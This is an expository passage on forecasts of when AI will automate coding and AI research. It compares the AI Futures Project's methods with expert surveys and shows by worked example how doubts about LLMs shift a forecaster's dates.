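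By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had two more methods for forecasting when the automated coder would arrive. One extrapolates uplift, and the other extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capability. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods could fail independently, but all three follow trends in the same LLM-based products, so an obstacle that LLMs can't get past would make all three wrong. The group's members also chose the settings themselves, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards the dates they already believed. Some readers trusted the revenue method least, because a company can sell more of the same AI without getting any closer to one that works without programmers.

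The forecasters know about the assumption. Kwa writes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless companies deliberately slow down or progress hits a wall, which for him includes a lack of new architectures. Kokotajlo finds most claims about the limits of current AI unconvincing, but two limits seem especially plausible to him, in learning continually and in learning from little data, and Byrnes thinks LLMs lack the ability to learn continually.

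Survey forecasts don't depend on a particular method, since respondents can allow for whatever inventions they think likely. This may partly explain why the survey dates in the table are later. But the AI Impacts survey is also three years old, and the Forecasting Research Institute says recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Karnofsky's odds fall in between, because he combined Cotra's 2020 estimates of training requirements with other kinds of evidence.

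Someone who doubts LLMs can use these models by treating their dates as conditional on present methods being enough. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of automated AI research by 2032 if present methods are enough, and two forecasters both think the chance is 10% if they aren't. A forecaster who is 60% confident that present methods are enough gets 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10%, or 52%. One who is 30% confident gets 31%. Their medians could be many years apart even though they used the same milestone and the same model.
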